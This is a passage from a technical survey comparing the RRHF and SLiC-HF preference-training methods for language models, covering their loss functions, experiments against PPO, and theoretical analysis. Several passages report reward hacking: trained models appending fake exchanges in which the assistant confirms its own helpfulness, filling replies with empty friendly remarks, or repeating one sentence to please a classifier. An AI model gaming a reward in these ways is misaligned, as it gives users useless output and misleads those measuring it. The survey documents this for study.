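On the same scale, the replies that people preferred averaged −1.24 and those they rejected averaged −1.48, so Alpaca's gain of 0.15 is more than half the gap between the two.

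Starting from Alpaca, RRHF with top-p sampling reached −0.96, while best-of-4 sampling from Alpaca without RRHF training reached −0.97. Three RRHF runs with diverse beam search gave −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. RRHF therefore seems to have matched both PPO and best-of-4 on Alpaca.

RRHF earned much higher rewards than PPO on LLaMA, but it could also raise perplexity, which is lower when another language model predicts the text better. Yuan and colleagues found that perplexity rose from 20.8 to 67.1 under RRHF with diverse beam search and to 42.5 under PPO. With ordinary beam search, RRHF had a perplexity of 17.0 and a slightly better reward of −1.27.

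The same reward model ranked the training responses, supplied PPO's rewards and scored the results. The comparison with PPO is fair because both methods optimised the same target. But the reported rewards measure how well each method raises this one model's score, and the model agrees with the human choices in its test set only 68.5% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues therefore also asked crowd workers to compare responses. Against PPO, RRHF had 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses. Excluding ties, RRHF won 52% of the time, but with so few comparisons the true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 65%. The result was much clearer against the dataset's preferred replies, where RRHF had 59 wins, 30 ties and 11 losses. On a shared set of 30 pairs, two workers gave the same verdict 57.7% of the time on average, but they picked opposite winners on only about 16% of pairs.

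The PPO baseline is another weakness. Yuan and colleagues used a single implementation, from the open-source library trlX, with settings meant for a different, 6-billion-parameter model. One of their own arguments against PPO is that it is sensitive to its settings, so a version tuned for Alpaca might have scored higher. The experiments support the claim that RRHF can match a PPO run of ordinary quality with a much simpler training setup, but they don't show that it matches PPO at its best.

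### The ranking loss and the quality of the samples

To test whether the ranking loss was necessary, Yuan and colleagues removed it and trained Alpaca only to imitate the highest-reward response. With ordinary beam search, the average reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14. Alpaca averaged −1.18 before this training, so imitation alone raised the reward by 0.04 and adding the ranking loss raised it by another 0.11. This is a single comparison, but the 0.11 difference is larger than the 0.04 spread among the three repeated runs.

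The quality of the training responses mattered at least as much. When Yuan and colleagues trained LLaMA, Alpaca and Alpaca-sft on only the two replies from the dataset, all three scored −1.31. LLaMA's weaker results in the main experiment therefore seem to come from its poor samples, not from an inability to learn. For Alpaca, −1.31 was worse than its score without training, because its own responses already scored higher than the human ones.

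They also repeated the procedure, sampling new responses from the trained model and training again. The table compares the rewards of the training responses with the reward that the trained model then achieved on test prompts:

| Starting model and training responses | Average of all responses | Average of the best response per prompt | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, dataset replies only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
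| Alpaca, own samples only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Alpaca, own samples and dataset replies | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| LLaMA, own samples and dataset replies | −2.18 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca, second round | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Alpaca, third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

Adding the dataset replies to Alpaca's own samples lowered the average quality of the training set but improved the trained model. The extra replies were sometimes better than all four samples, which raised the average quality of the best response. They also gave the ranking loss more poor responses to rank against, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

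### RRHF as a best-of-n learner

In the first four rows of that table, the trained model's reward is within 0.07 of the average reward of the best response to each prompt. Yuan and colleagues consider this their most important finding and conclude that RRHF learns from best-of-n sampling.

Their formula for the claim doesn't quite match the evidence. It sets the trained policy's expected reward equal to

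maxᵢ E[R(x, yᵢ)]

which is the average reward of the best single source of responses. The table reports E[maxᵢ R(x, yᵢ)], the average reward of the best response to each prompt. If two sources each give rewards of 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, the first quantity is 0.5 and the second is 0.75. Best-of-n sampling achieves the second.

The full loss doesn't train the policy to match best-of-n sampling either. The imitation term alone would, because with enough data and a flexible enough model, it is lowest when the policy reproduces the distribution of winning responses. But the ranking loss can pull the policy away from that distribution. Suppose the starting model gives a mediocre response 90% of the time and a better one of the same length 10% of the time. In a sample of four, the better response appears at least once 34% of the time, so best-of-4 still returns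 the mediocre one 66% of the time. A policy that copied best-of-4 exactly would therefore make the mediocre response more likely than the better one, and the ranking loss would keep pushing to reverse that order.

The ablation raises a similar difficulty for calling RRHF a "best-of-n learner". The best training responses had an average reward of −1.00. Alpaca reached −1.14 with ordinary beam search when trained by imitation alone, and −1.03 when the ranking loss was added. The imitation term trains the policy to reproduce the best of n responses, but it fell well short of their average reward without the ranking term, which has a different objective. "Best-of-n learner" fairly describes the rewards that RRHF reached in these experiments, but the loss doesn't guarantee that result.

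The gap between the trained model and the best training responses also grows with repeated training, from 0.07 in the first round to 0.19 in the second and 0.29 in the third. The way responses were scored may explain part of this. Models trained over several rounds sometimes added an imaginary exchange in which the user asks whether the reply was helpful and harmless and the assistant confirms that it was, and the reward model scored this highly. Yuan and colleagues cut such text from the test responses but not from the training ones. They report that without the cut the rewards stay close to the training maxima, but some of that reward then comes from the added text, which is useless to the user.

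Human raters saw some benefit from a second round. They compared the first-round and second-round models on 100 pairs, preferring the second-round model in 10 and rating the other 90 as ties.

### Sampling during training

Yuan and colleagues also tried an online version of RRHF, which updates the sampling model every 32 training steps. The average reward rose to 0.34, far above every other result, but perplexity rose to 63.8. The model had learned to exploit the reward model by answering prompts with friendly, empty remarks, thanking the user and offering more help. Adding a small KL penalty to the reward lowered perplexity to 19.8 and the average reward to −0.86, which was still higher than ordinary RRHF's.

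A second experiment showed the same problem, but this time it could not be detected from perplexity. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, to complete film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Ordinary RRHF reached a reward of 0.861, and PPO without a KL penalty reached 0.796. Online RRHF without a KL penalty reached 0.990, with almost the same perplexity as ordinary RRHF. But its reviews repeated the same sentence recommending the film, whatever the opening lines said.

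A fixed set of responses makes it harder for the policy to exploit the reward model in this way, because the reward model can only rank text that already exists. That helps explain why ordinary RRHF worked without a KL penalty or a reference model. It was also much faster. On eight A100 GPUs, ordinary RRHF took 4 to 6 hours to sample the responses and usually another 4 to 6 to train, while online training took about 30. However, RRHF uses more GPU memory per prompt than PPO because it has to process all the responses to a prompt together.

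### RRHF as a reward model and the Wombat experiment

Since RRHF trains the policy's scores to follow a ranking, those scores can also serve as rewards. Yuan and colleagues tested this on pairs from the dataset by checking how often the human-preferred reply had the higher p. Alpaca trained with RRHF had an accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 45.1% for Alpaca without further training and 46.0% for the PPO-trained version, both below the 50% expected from guessing. PPO had raised the average reward of Alpaca's own responses as much as RRHF did, but it had barely changed how the model scored responses it had not generated. The reward model that had ranked RRHF's training data was more accurate than all three, at 68.5%.

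For a test closer to how developers build a chatbot, Yuan and colleagues trained a model called Wombat on the prompts used for Alpaca. Each prompt had five responses: two from ChatGPT, one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one from LLaMA and one from Alpaca. ChatGPT graded every response from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the sum of the four grades was the reward. About 46,000 of the 52,000 prompts produced usable grades. Training started from Alpaca and took four hours on eight A100 GPUs.

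On a set of 80 test questions, Wombat scored 616 points to Alpaca's 567. It also beat a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on ChatGPT's responses, by 612 to 574, which suggests that training on rankings improved it in ways that imitating a stronger model did not. It lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669, which Yuan and colleagues attribute mainly to weaker logical reasoning. ChatGPT wrote two of the five responses to each prompt and graded all five, so any preference it had for its own style would have affected the rankings.

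## How SLiC-HF trains on preferred and rejected responses

For each pair of responses, SLiC-HF raises the log-probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one until the gap reaches a set size. Its imitation term keeps the model near its SFT starting point. The name stands for "sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback". Largely the same Google team developed the underlying method, SLiC, in 2022 without using human judgments.

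### SLiC and its calibration losses

SFT data usually contain one correct output for each input. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model trained this way learns to give plausible texts a high probability but never learns to compare them. One symptom is that the output of beam search gets worse past a certain beam width, even though a wider search considers more candidates.

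SLiC adds a training stage after SFT. The fine-tuned model generates several candidates for each training input. A similarity function scores each candidate by comparing the model's internal representation of it with that of the reference text. Training then continues with a calibration loss, which brings the candidates' probabilities into line with their scores. Zhao and colleagues tried four such losses on summarisation with a 500-million-parameter model. The table gives the relative gain in ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference, over the fine-tuned model:

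| Calibration loss | What lowers it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The better candidate in a pair leads by a fixed margin | 4.27% |
| Margin | The better candidate leads by a margin proportional to the difference in similarity | 3.63% |
| List rank | Every candidate leads every worse one, by more when they are further apart in the ranking (BRIO's loss) | 3.49% |
| Reward | Candidates with high similarity take a larger share of the candidates' total probability | 3.47% |

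The original SLiC paper concludes from the rank loss's better results that the order of the candidates matters more than their exact similarity to the reference text. The evidence for this is thin, because the list rank loss also uses only the order and did slightly worse than the margin loss, which uses the similarity values. But SLiC-HF uses the rank loss because it is simple and suits human comparisons, which usually record which of two responses is better but not by how much.

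SLiC compares total log-probabilities without dividing by length, which RRHF does. Before calibration, turning off length correction in beam search lowered the model's score by about 5%. After calibration, the correction made almost no difference, with gains of 3.42% with it and 3.31% without it.

The 2022 experiments also tested how much calibration depends on an extra term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Calibration gained 4.06% with a cross-entropy term on the reference text, 4.09% with a KL penalty, and 3.48% with neither, about 85% as much. But a model trained with BRIO's ranking loss alone could not generate summaries, so the importance of the extra term seems to depend on the rest of the training setup. SLiC-HF keeps the cross-entropy term, which doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory.

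### The SLiC-HF loss

For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺, rejected response y⁻ and imitation target y_ref, the loss is

L = max(0, δ − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x)) − λ log π(y_ref | x)

The first part is a hinge loss that reaches zero when the log-probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected response by at least δ. The second part is the SFT loss on y_ref, weighted by λ. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1 in their experiments.

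Suppose the preferred response has a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −41.5. The preferred response trails by 0.5, so with δ = 1 the hinge loss is 1 + 42 − 41.5 = 1.5. Until the loss reaches zero, raising the preferred response's log-probability by 0.1 or lowering the rejected response's by 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.1. If training moves the two values to −41.3 and −42.3, the preferred response leads by exactly 1, and the hinge loss and its gradient are both zero. The preferred response has gone from 0.6 times as probable as the rejected one to 2.7 times as probable. The pair has no further effect through the hinge unless later updates shrink the lead below 1.

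RRHF's ranking loss reaches zero once the preferred response scores as high as the rejected one, while DPO's logistic loss never quite reaches zero. Every DPO pair also starts with a margin of zero, but in SLiC-HF, a pair that the SFT model already ranks correctly by 1 or more contributes nothing to the ranking part of the loss from the first step.

The hinge constrains only the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so values of −60 and −61 would satisfy it just as well, although both responses would then be far less probable than before. The imitation term helps prevent such a decline by keeping the probability of y_ref high. Both parts of the loss sum over tokens, so λ alone sets their relative strength, whereas in RRHF the balance also depends on response length. While the hinge is active, raising the preferred response's log-probability by 1 lowers the loss by 1, and raising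 that of y_ref by 1 lowers it by λ.

The target y_ref can be the human-written reference from the SFT data or the best of the model's own samples. If y_ref is the best sample and also the preferred response in the pair, both parts of the loss increase its log-probability, with a combined slope of 1 + λ.

### Later versions of the loss

Several later works use the name SLiC for something different. In a follow-up from the same group, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, rewrite the hinge as

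max(0, 1 − γ[log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)])

This loss reaches zero at a lead of 1/γ. They set γ to 0.05, which requires a lead of 20, compared with 1 in the original experiments. They dropped the imitation term because it did not significantly improve their results. They also tested a version that replaces each log-probability with the log-ratio of the policy to the SFT model, as in DPO.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the log-ratio version as the SLiC-HF loss and refers readers to the "hinge" option in the open-source training library TRL. The two versions can behave differently on the same pair. With starting values of −42 and −41.5, the original loss reaches zero once the difference has moved by 1.5. The log-ratio version with β = 0.1 and δ = 1 starts from a margin of zero and reaches zero loss only once the difference has moved by 10. The guide's formula also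 has no imitation term, whereas *RePO* (2025) counts a regularisation term as one of SLiC-HF's two main features. Readers therefore need to check which loss produced a result labelled "SLiC".

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimates how much each training pair contributes to performance on a separate validation set. With a hinge loss on normalised log-likelihoods, this estimate is exactly zero for every pair that has already passed the margin. This saves effort on easy pairs, but a growing share of the dataset may stop contributing as training goes on.

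### Human pairs and sampled pairs

The experiments used a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper that showed PPO could train a summariser people preferred to the human-written references. The dataset contains about 117,000 training posts, each with a summary by the original poster, and about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. Most of the compared summaries came from OpenAI models.

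SLiC-HF can train directly on these comparisons, which Zhao and colleagues call the direct variant. This is nearly as simple to run as SFT, but the data are off-policy.

The sample-and-rank variant creates its own pairs. The SFT model generates eight summaries of each post, and another model, trained on the human comparisons, ranks them. Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of model for the ranking, both built from the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an open Google model that turns one text into another.

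The pointwise reward model takes a post and one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad", and the probability of "Good" is the summary's score. The pairwise ranker takes a post and two summaries, labelled A and B, and outputs the letter of the better one. On held-out human comparisons, the ranker matched the human preference 73.23% of the time and the reward model 71.34%. The human labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time, so both models matched a labeller's choice about as often as another labeller would.

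Unlike the standard reward model described earlier, this one is trained on summaries labeled "Good" if they won their comparison and "Bad" if they lost. An average summary is therefore labeled "Good" when compared with a poor one and "Bad" when compared with an excellent one. A Bradley-Terry reward model avoids this conflict because its loss uses only the difference between the two scores. The ranker's advantage of about two points is over a "Good" or "Bad" classifier, so it does not show that ranking pairs is better than learning a Bradley-Terry reward.

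A pairwise ranker doesn't give scores to sort by, and its preferences can form a cycle, so Zhao and colleagues choose the pairs with a knockout tournament. With eight candidates, the ranker compares four pairs, then the four winners in two pairs, then the last two. Each comparison eliminates one candidate and gives one training pair, so m candidates give m − 1 pairs. Eight candidates give 7 of the 28 possible pairs, and the overall winner is the preferred response in three of them. A good candidate that loses to the overall winner in the first round appears only once, as a rejected response.

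Later rounds match strong candidates with one another, so high-scoring summaries make up more of the training data. Liu and colleagues tested whether this helps, using DPO's loss and eight samples per post. They compared the full tournament with its first round alone, which gives four pairs per post. The full tournament raised the win rate over reference summaries from 88.6% to 90.7% as measured by the ranker, which had also chosen the pairs, but only from 68.5% to 68.6% as measured by PaLM 2-L, a separate Google model prompted with a few examples.

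### Results on Reddit summaries

The policy in the main 2023 experiments was a T5 model with 770 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues measured how often the pairwise ranker preferred its summaries to the human-written references:

| Training | Judge used to select the data | Imitation target | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | none | human reference | 23.6 | 44.96% |
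| More SFT on preferred summaries from the human data | none | – | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| More SFT on the best of eight samples | reward model | – | 27.7 | 63.24% |
| More SFT on the best of eight samples | ranker | – | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | none | human reference | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | reward model | human reference | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | reward model | best sample | 38.6 | 83.52% |
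| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | ranker | human reference | 38.0 | 86.21% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | ranker | best sample | 37.5 | 85.51% |

Further SFT on the samples ranked highest reached a win rate of 65.43%, while SLiC-HF with the same kind of target for its imitation term reached 85.51%. Both started from the same SFT model and used the same ranker and eight samples per post, so the 20-point gain came from adding the hinge loss on pairs. The choice of imitation target made little difference, so sample-and-rank can work on tasks without written reference texts.

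The same ranker chose the training pairs and scored the results, which favours the two runs that used it. Their lead of 2 to 4 points over the runs with the reward model could come partly from training on the same preferences used for scoring. The direct variant did not learn from the ranker's labels, but its result also depends on the ranker. As training continued, its summaries kept getting longer even as its loss fell. Zhao and colleagues used the ranker to pick a checkpoint where the growth was still moderate, and the 82.92% comes from that checkpoint.

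SLiC-HF suggests that the growth in length comes from training on other models' summaries, since sample-and-rank converged reliably. Summing log-probabilities may also contribute. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a preferred summary of 40 tokens starts with a total 15 lower than a rejected one of 25. With a margin of 1, the hinge stays active until training has raised the preferred summary's total by 16 relative to the rejected one's. Pairs in which people chose the longer summary would then keep contributing gradient after most other pairs had stopped. This can't be the whole explanation, because sample-and-rank uses the same sums.

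Liu and colleagues later compared the two data sources with more than one judge, using the original hinge on log-probabilities without the imitation term. On the Reddit data, direct training had a win rate of 86.9% and sample-and-rank 90.2% when the ranker was the judge, but 60.5% and 67.3% when PaLM 2-L was the judge. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the win rates with PaLM 2-L as judge were 15.7% for direct training and 30.7% for sample-and-rank. Sampling from the model's own distribution thus seems to matter more than the small gap in the original ablation suggests, and the ranker's win rates look inflated in absolute terms.

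### Human ratings and the comparison with PPO

Zhao and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare four summaries for each of 100 posts, with three workers on every post:

| | Human reference | SFT | More SFT on best samples | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best | 13% | 5% | 5% | 73% |
| Average quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.17 | 3.10 | 3.32 | 3.82 |
| Judged factual | 94.2% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 96.6% |

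The remaining 4% of cases had no preferred summary. The SLiC-HF model was trained with the ranker and used the best sample as its imitation target. It still did better when the researchers compared summaries of similar length relative to the reference. The preference for SLiC-HF is too large to be an artefact of the ranker's scoring. Its advantage in factual accuracy is much less certain because it amounts to roughly five judgments out of about 300 per system.

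For the comparison with PPO, Zhao and colleagues did not train a PPO model. They took the published summaries of the OpenAI project's larger PPO model, with about 6 billion parameters, and had crowd workers compare them with SLiC-HF's:

| T5 model, 770M | OpenAI model, 6B | Win rate of T5 model | Average quality | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 56% | 3.59 against 3.48 | 23.7 against 24.6 |
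| SLiC-HF with ranker | PPO | 66% | 3.85 against 3.61 | 36.9 against 33.0 |
| SLiC-HF with reward model | PPO | 56% | 3.78 against 3.70 | 38.4 against 33.0 |

Only the 66% result is statistically significant. Going by the first row, the T5 model may already have been slightly ahead before either method was applied. SLiC-HF with the reward model beat PPO by the same 56% to 44%, so in that comparison the two methods appear to have improved their starting models by about the same amount. The evidence for an advantage over PPO comes from the version with the ranker.

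That version had other advantages. Its ranker had 11 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for PPO's reward model, although Zhao and colleagues report that the two were about equally accurate. It generated summaries with a beam search that kept four candidates, while Stiennon and colleagues took the single most probable token at each step. Its summaries were also about four words longer, and when Zhao and colleagues controlled for length, SLiC-HF's win rate was similar to PPO's.

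Length is a concern on this task. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models had learned to write longer summaries, and that controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred them to the references by about 5 points. The task limited summaries to fewer than 48 tokens, and the trained models tended to write close to that limit, which restricted how much PPO could gain from longer summaries. Their reward models were also biased towards length. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher about 63% to 66% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. SLiC-HF's judges were trained on the same human comparisons and may well have picked up the same bias.

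SLiC-HF was compared with existing outputs from a PPO model that its developers had tuned for this task, so a careless re-implementation can't explain the result. This is an advantage over the PPO baseline in the RRHF experiments. But the two systems also differ in architecture, size, judge and decoding, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of replacing PPO with a hinge loss. It supports the claim that SLiC-HF was competitive with a strong PPO system from 2020 while using a policy about an eighth of the size.

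### Scale, computation and memory

Zhao and colleagues varied the size of the policy and the number of samples per post, again using the ranker to score the results:

| Training | Policy size | Samples per post | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 770M | – | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| SFT | 11B | – | 24.1 | 62.34% |
| SLiC-HF | 770M | 8 | 38.0 | 86.21% |
| SLiC-HF | 770M | 64 | 40.5 | 86.41% |
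| SLiC-HF | 11B | 8 | 36.9 | 96.10% |

The small model with SLiC-HF scored far above the large model with SFT alone. Using the larger policy improved the SLiC-HF result by 10 points, but using eight times as many samples added only 0.2 points. The ranker's scores may understate the benefit of extra samples. In Liu and colleagues' tournament experiments with DPO's loss, going from 8 to 64 samples raised the win rate by only 0.5 points when the ranker was the judge, but by 2.5 points when PaLM 2-L was.

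The case for SLiC-HF also rests on cost. If the policy has p parameters, the comparison in the 2023 paper is as follows:

| | PPO | SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | SLiC-HF, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra models | reward, value and SFT | ranker | none |
| Generated summaries | 1 million | 800,000 | none |
| Parameters in memory during training | 4p | p | p |
| Parameters updated at each step | 2p | p | p |
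| Summaries that can be generated in parallel | one batch | whole training set | – |

The PPO column assumes that all four models are the same size, as they were in the OpenAI project. Sample-and-rank doesn't generate many fewer summaries than PPO. The paper's text implies a higher figure than its table, since eight samples for each of 123,169 posts is about 985,000. The saving comes from doing all the sampling before training starts. PPO has to update the policy before it can generate the next batch, so with the larger model's batches of 256, a million summaries take about 3,900 rounds, one after another. SLiC-HF draws all its samples from the fixed SFT model, so any number of machines can share the work. The eight samples for a post can also reuse a single encoding of that post, which helps when the input is much longer than the output.

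Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their larger model with PPO. Zhao and colleagues give no matching figure for SLiC-HF, so their comparison shows where it can save time and memory but not how much a full run would save. The single p in the table also leaves out the ranker, which isn't in memory while the policy trains but which a developer still has to train and run. In the main experiments the ranker was 14 times the size of the policy, and smaller T5 judges did not converge reliably. The direct variant doesn't need a ranker during training, but its summaries keep getting longer, so a developer still needs a ranker or human raters to decide when to stop.

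## Which parts of RRHF and SLiC-HF fit the pairwise form

RRHF and SLiC-HF each add a ranking term to an imitation term, and only the ranking terms fit the pairwise potential-based form. They fit it in the weak sense because their margins are differences of per-response scores, but not in the strong sense because those scores don't compare the policy with a reference model.

| Part of the loss | Score or target | Cycle test | Shift test | Weak sense | Strong sense |
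|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF, ranking term | Average log-probability per token | passes | passes | yes | no |
| RRHF, imitation term | Log-probability of the highest-reward response | no margin to test | fails | no | no |
| SLiC-HF, ranking term | Total log-probability | passes | passes | yes | no |
| SLiC-HF, imitation term | Log-probability of the reference text or best sample | no margin to test | fails | no | no |
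| Later "SLiC" hinge on log-ratios | β times the log-ratio of policy to reference model | passes | passes | yes | yes |

### The ranking terms

RRHF applies f(m) = max(0, −m) to every pair, where the margin m is the better response's average log-probability minus the worse one's. SLiC-HF applies f(m) = max(0, δ − m), where m is the same difference in total log-probability. Each score depends only on the prompt, the policy and one response, so the margins around any cycle sum to zero. In the earlier four-response RRHF example, A, B and D scored −1.2, −0.9 and −1.1. The margins are −0.3 for A over B, 0.2 for B over D and 0.1 for D over A, which sum to zero. Adding 1 to every score leaves the margins unchanged.

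The rewards or human labels only decide which response in a pair counts as better. A hinge switches pairs off based on the margin alone, so the switch is part of f and not a gate between responses. Every pair also has the same weight, except in the variant by Hiss and colleagues, which gives A and B a weight of 0.73 but A and D a weight of 0.95, although both pairs are responses to the same prompt.

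### The imitation terms

The imitation terms in RRHF and SLiC-HF depend on the level of one score, so no function of margins can reproduce them. If the average log-probability of every response in the same example rose by 0.1, RRHF's ranking term would stay at 0.8, but its imitation term would fall from 12 to 11. Similarly, raising every log-probability by 1 lowers SLiC-HF's imitation term by λ.

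RRHF's imitation target also depends on the whole set of responses, because it is the response with the highest reward. Suppose A has the highest reward and B the second highest. While A is in the set, the imitation term ignores B and the ranking term pushes B down. If A is removed, B becomes the imitation target and the loss pushes it up. In a sum over pairs, removing A would only delete the pairs that contain it, but here it also adds an imitation term for B. SLiC-HF has the same dependence when it imitates the best sample, but not when it imitates a human-written reference.

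Because a policy's probabilities sum to 1, one can also write the imitation term with score differences:

−log π(y | x) = log Σ exp(log π(y′ | x) − log π(y | x))

where the sum runs over every possible response y′. The right-hand side passes the shift test. But the logarithm stands outside the sum and joins all the responses in one expression, so it does not split into pairs. Written this way, the imitation term is a listwise loss over every text the model could produce.

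### The missing reference model

The strong sense requires DPO's score, which is β times the log-ratio of policy to reference model. With β = 1, SLiC-HF's score differs from DPO's by log π₀(y | x), which varies between responses. The two scores would give the same margins only if the reference model gave every response the same probability. RRHF also divides by length, so its margins could match DPO's only if all responses were also the same length.

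Because of this difference, the same margin can correspond to different reward gaps. Suppose the preferred response starts 0.5 behind in log-probability in one pair and 0.9 ahead in another. If training brings both leads to 1, SLiC-HF's ranking loss is the same for both pairs, but the implied reward gap in the KL-regularised problem is 1.5β for the first and 0.1β for the second.

The version of SLiC in Tang and colleagues' GPO family applies the hinge to log-ratios and has no imitation term. Their theorem on equivalence with RLHF therefore covers the last row of the table above, but not the loss in the SLiC-HF paper. The two losses can even differ in which response ends up more probable. If the preferred response's log-probability starts 20 below the rejected one's, SLiC-HF with δ = 1 closes the gap and adds a lead of 1. With β = 0.1 and a threshold of 1, the log-ratio version stops once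 the gap has narrowed by 10, which leaves the preferred response about 22,000 times less probable than the rejected one.

In *RAINBOW PO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) split preference-optimisation methods into seven components and reach a compatible conclusion. They place SLiC in the same family as DPO and IPO only "without SFT loss". They also list the SFT model as SLiC-HF's reference policy, explaining that it enters through the regularisation term. In the loss they print, the reference model only supplies a text to imitate, and its probabilities do not appear.

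A score without a reference model can still have a known optimum, though a different one from RLHF's. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, start from the Luce choice rule. This rule assumes that an annotator has an implicit probability distribution p⋆ over responses and prefers A to B with probability

p⋆(A) / [p⋆(A) + p⋆(B)]

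The preference model is the Bradley-Terry model with log p⋆ as the reward. If the loss is logistic and the score is the policy's log-probability, the policy that minimises the loss is p⋆. With DPO's score, the minimising policy is proportional to π₀ times p⋆ to the power 1/β, where π₀ is the reference model. For example, suppose there are only two responses, equally probable under π₀, and people prefer A 60% of the time. The minimising policy gives A a probability of 60% with the plain log-probability, and 98% with DPO's score and β = 0.1.

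Dumoulin and colleagues prove that the logistic loss also recovers p⋆ with RRHF's score when annotators and model both follow a version of the rule that uses length-normalised log-probabilities. They consider this version more realistic. To show why, they trained a language model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a synthetic annotator. Under the plain rule, which matches SLiC-HF's score, it preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 tokens 97% of the time, although it had been trained only on long ones. Under the length-normalised rule, it preferred the shorter sentences 5% of the time.

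So the lack of a reference model does not by itself rule out a theory of RRHF and SLiC-HF. But these optima depend on the logistic loss, and Dumoulin and colleagues state that their theorem does not apply to either method.

### What the ranking terms recover

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability q, and many of them have compared the two. Leave out the imitation term and let the policy choose any margin m for A over B. The expected loss is

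q f(m) + (1 − q) f(−m)

For the logistic loss, the slope of this expression is σ(m) − q, which is zero when m = log(q / (1 − q)). This margin is 0.41 when q = 0.6 and 4.60 when q = 0.99, so a stronger preference produces a larger margin.

For the SLiC-HF hinge, the slope of the expected loss between −δ and δ is 1 − 2q, which is negative whenever most people prefer A. Beyond δ, only the people who prefer B contribute to the loss, and the slope is 1 − q, which is positive. The best margin is therefore δ, whether 60% or 99% of people prefer A.

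RRHF's hinge has its corner at zero. If a fraction q of people prefer A to B, and m is A's margin over B, the expected loss is (1 − q)m when m is positive and q|m| when m is negative. The expected loss is therefore smallest at a tie, even if 99% of people prefer A. If every label favors A, the loss is zero for any correct ordering, and also for a tie.

The same calculation for other losses in the GPO family gives:

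| Loss | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.99 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0 | 0.41 | 4.60 | no finite minimum |
| Exponential | 0 | 0.20 | 2.30 | no finite minimum |
| Squared, with target 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1 |
| SLiC-HF hinge | anything from −δ to δ | δ | δ | δ or more |
| RRHF hinge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or more |

The last column describes datasets with one label per pair, where the logistic loss pushes margins towards infinity, as with DPO earlier. Tang and colleagues note that the hinge and squared losses reduce this problem. The hinge thus avoids training the policy as if a single label made the preference certain, but it also discards the strength of a preference where repeated labels would reveal it. Tang and colleagues add that when preferred and rejected samples are separable, the hinge finds the boundary with the largest margin. That is true of support vector machines, the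 classifiers from which the hinge loss comes, because they also penalise large weights. The hinge alone is zero for every lead of δ or more, so it does not favour one such lead over another.

RRHF ranks responses by a reward model's scores, so each pair has one fixed order and the noiseless case applies. The noisy case still matters if the policy cannot distinguish similar pairs with opposite labels. The policy must then assign the same margin to all of them, and q becomes the share of those pairs in which the response similar to A is ranked higher.

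With three or more responses, the margins can no longer vary independently, because the margin between A and C must equal the sum of the margins between A and B and between B and C. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that, under the Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 77.8% of the time. For these rates, the logistic loss recovers margins of 0.41, 0.85 and 1.25, and the first two sum to the third apart from rounding.

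The expected SLiC-HF hinge loss on each pair is lowest when the response most people prefer leads by δ, but all three margins can't equal δ because A's margin over C is the sum of A's margin over B and B's margin over C. If people compare all three pairs equally often and δ = 1, the total expected loss is lowest, at 2.04, when A and B tie and both lead C by 1. Giving A a lead of 1 over B would raise its lead over C to 2 and the total loss to 2.07. The hinge therefore ranks A and B as equal although most people prefer A to B. If instead 90% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and 98.8% prefer A to C, the best margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C.

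For separate pairs, the SLiC-HF hinge recovers which response the majority prefers. Tang and colleagues link their condition, a negative slope at zero, to Bayes consistency, which roughly means that minimising the loss gives the margin the right sign. The SLiC-HF hinge meets this condition for any δ above zero. RRHF's hinge does not meet it, because its slope is −1 on one side of zero and 0 on the other.

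The later revision of Gaikwad's preprint adds an argument for the hinge loss from classification theory. As a policy's hinge loss approaches its minimum, its excess error in choosing winners is guaranteed to shrink in proportion to the excess loss. The guarantee for the logistic loss is weaker, with the error shrinking only with the square root of the excess loss.

### The work left to the imitation term

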